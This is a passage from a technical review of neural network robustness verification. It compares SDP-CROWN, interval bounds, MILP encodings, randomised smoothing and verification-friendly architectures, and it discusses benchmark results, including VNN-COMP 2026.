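for all points within distance 1 of the origin. CROWN's lines give f ≥ −(x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1, whose minimum over the ball is about −1.71. SDP-CROWN replaces the constant −1 with −0.71, and the minimum becomes −1.41, which is exact.

For one layer of n ReLUs with the ball centred at zero, this can shrink the constant by a factor of up to √n. Deeper networks have no such formula, so Chiu and colleagues measured the improvement. The method adds one parameter per layer, whereas a full SDP adds about n². The table gives the percentage of 200 test images that each of four methods certified.

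| Network | l2 radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Lipschitz bound | SDP-CROWN | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 1.5 | 36 | 29 | 32.5 | 54 |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 77 | 79.5 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 0 | 3 | 33 | 49.5 | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 2.5 | 5 | 47.5 | 63.5 | 72.5 |

The CIFAR-10 ConvLarge network has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. On this network, SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image and α-CROWN took 47. β-CROWN, which adds branching, averaged 289 seconds, so some of its failures may be timeouts. α-CROWN does not branch, so its low score reflects loose bounds rather than an interrupted search.

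However, Chiu and colleagues retrained all of these networks to have a small Lipschitz bound, which limits how far the output can move for each unit of distance the input moves. This helps so much that the method in the "Lipschitz bound" column, which only multiplies together one such limit per layer, certifies 77% of images on the MNIST ConvLarge network. The results therefore show that SDP-CROWN can verify networks that were not trained on CROWN or interval bounds, but not that it would do as well on an arbitrary network.

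The improvement is also specific to l2 perturbations. With l-infinity perturbations, the permitted inputs already form a box, so CROWN's lines cover no extra inputs.

### What interval bounds are still good for

Interval bounds rarely certify anything on these networks by themselves, but other methods can use them as intermediate bounds. Interval bounds are exact for each neuron in the first hidden layer, because only one affine layer separates that neuron from the input box. Tighter methods are needed only from the second layer on.

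Maleki and colleagues use intervals in this way at every layer, and to account for the products that their relaxation leaves out. For an active ReLU with output z, z² equals z times the input, which is a weighted sum of products between z and the previous layer's values. The relaxation represents a few of these products explicitly and uses interval arithmetic to bound the sum of the rest. The bound is loose, but it keeps the relaxation valid without a variable for every product.

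Exact solvers need ranges too. Tsay describes the usual encoding, in which each unstable ReLU with input z and output v gets a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ z − L(1 − a), v ≤ Ua

Here L and U are the ends of the neuron's range. If interval arithmetic shows that a neuron is stable, the solver doesn't need the variable a, which halves the number of on-off combinations. For the remaining neurons, narrower ranges make the solver's LP relaxation tighter, so the solver usually explores fewer cases.

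Interval bounds can also prove properties directly when a network has few inputs, because a verifier can split the input box into small pieces. Cutting each of five inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, which is feasible on a graphics processor, but doing the same for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image would give 10⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

### How large a network can be verified

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VNN-COMP 2026 includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but only five of their inputs vary. It also includes VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, with properties that allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Including a network in the competition does not mean that anyone can prove the hardest of these properties.

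Other benchmarks show where verification is still difficult. The vision transformer benchmark uses shallow, narrow networks with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because transformers are hard to verify. The object-detection benchmark replaces most of the original YOLOv2 model with a much smaller network.

*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) reports proofs at a much larger scale. Using α,β-CROWN-based verification on a logistics model with 105.8 million parameters, it reports that 4 of 10 sampled problems were robust to perturbations of 5%. But the paper's other results cast doubt on its evaluation. On an IBP-trained MNIST network, verified accuracy rises from 18% at radius 0.01 to 78% at 0.08. It should not rise, because any proof at the larger radius also covers the smaller one. The difference is far too large to come from sampling 512 images.

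The more reliable evidence suggests that, when every pixel can change, image classifiers without special training can be verified only up to tens of thousands of neurons and only at small l-infinity radii. Maleki and colleagues' convolutional networks are about this size, although their training is unknown. At larger radii, such as 2/255, most of a network's measured robustness can remain unproved, as it did for the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network.

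Guarantees for larger classifiers usually come from randomised smoothing, which Li and colleagues list as scaling to full ImageNet. Smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the network's most common answer. The guarantee applies to this smoothed classifier, not to the original network, and has a small probability of being wrong, often set at 0.1%. Jovanović and colleagues note that smoothing also adds computation to every prediction.

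### Changing the network instead

Someone who controls the weights can change the network to make it easier to verify. Any proof then applies to the new network, so they have to check its accuracy again.

The obvious way to change an existing network is to fine-tune it with a verifiability term in the loss. Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with IBP or PGD might give different certification rates, but they trained all their networks from scratch. The distillation method described earlier is a tested alternative, though it trains a new network instead of adjusting the old one. It lowered accuracy under attack by less than three points.

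Verifiability terms are also useful outside classification. Tsay trained small networks to stand in for complicated functions inside optimisation problems, where an exact solver must search over the whole network. Besides the penalty on interval widths described earlier, Tsay tested a penalty on unstable neurons and one on the gap between the network's output and its LP bound at each training point. Solving the LP also gives the gradient for the gap penalty. These terms cut solving times by up to four orders of magnitude while keeping accuracy competitive.

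A more radical option is to choose an architecture that is easy to bound. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build each network as a difference of two parts,

f(x) = g(x) − h(x),

where neither g nor h has any negative weights. Both parts can then only rise when an input rises. If the input box runs from corner x_low to corner x_high, the output must lie between g(x_low) − h(x_high) and g(x_high) − h(x_low). Computing both limits takes two forward passes. Interval arithmetic is exact on each part of such a network, and all the looseness comes from the final subtraction.

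The width of the resulting interval depends on how the network divides the function between g and h. For example, f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| lies between 0 and 1 when x is between 0 and 2, but one choice of g and h gives the interval [−2, 2] and another gives [−1, 1]. Fingerhut and colleagues therefore add the interval's width to the training loss. They prove a lower limit on the width any such division can achieve, and training came within 0.5% of it. On deep networks, the intervals were only 5.1% wider than α-CROWN's and took orders of magnitude less time to compute.

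The table shows how much the architecture reduces accuracy, measured by R², the share of variation in the target that the network explains. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

| Task | Layers | Ordinary network | Difference of monotone parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function of one variable | 2 | 0.9837 | 0.9858 |
| Function of one variable | 4 | 0.9998 | 0.9895 |
| Function of one variable | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.9964 |
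| Pendulum | 3 | 0.9942 | 0.9878 |
| Pendulum | 8 | 0.9931 | 0.9868 |
| Water tanks | 3 | 0.9997 | 0.9993 |
| Water tanks | 8 | 0.9985 | 0.9984 |

The losses are larger than they look, because the unexplained variation roughly doubles on the pendulum task and rises from 0.02% to 1.05% for the four-layer network on the function of one variable. These are also simple regression problems, so the results are weak evidence about accuracy losses in image classification, where IBP training can reduce standard accuracy by more than 18 points.

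### Better networks or better verifiers

Besides these practical gains, there is a theoretical reason to build networks to be verified. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can certify even a fixed fraction of the true robust radius on every network. To avoid this limit, Fingerhut and colleagues restrict the architecture.

The theoretical limit concerns the worst possible networks, however, so a verifier could still work well on the networks people train. Retraining also can't always replace a verifier that works regardless of how the network was trained. An auditor may have to assess a finished network without being allowed to change it, and a user may want to check a property that training didn't target, such as robustness at a larger radius.

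Building a verifier is also becoming easier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It came second in VNN-COMP 2026 with 1,947 proofs, 35 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of research. Faster development makes it easier to try new relaxations and ways of splitting problems, but it doesn't remove the theoretical limit.

Developers who need proofs for image classifiers under l-infinity perturbations, and who control the training, are currently better off training the network to be verified. On ordinary networks of the same size, even the best verifiers leave most of the measured robustness unproved. The choice is less clear for small control networks with few inputs, because splitting the input box can often prove the property without loss of accuracy.
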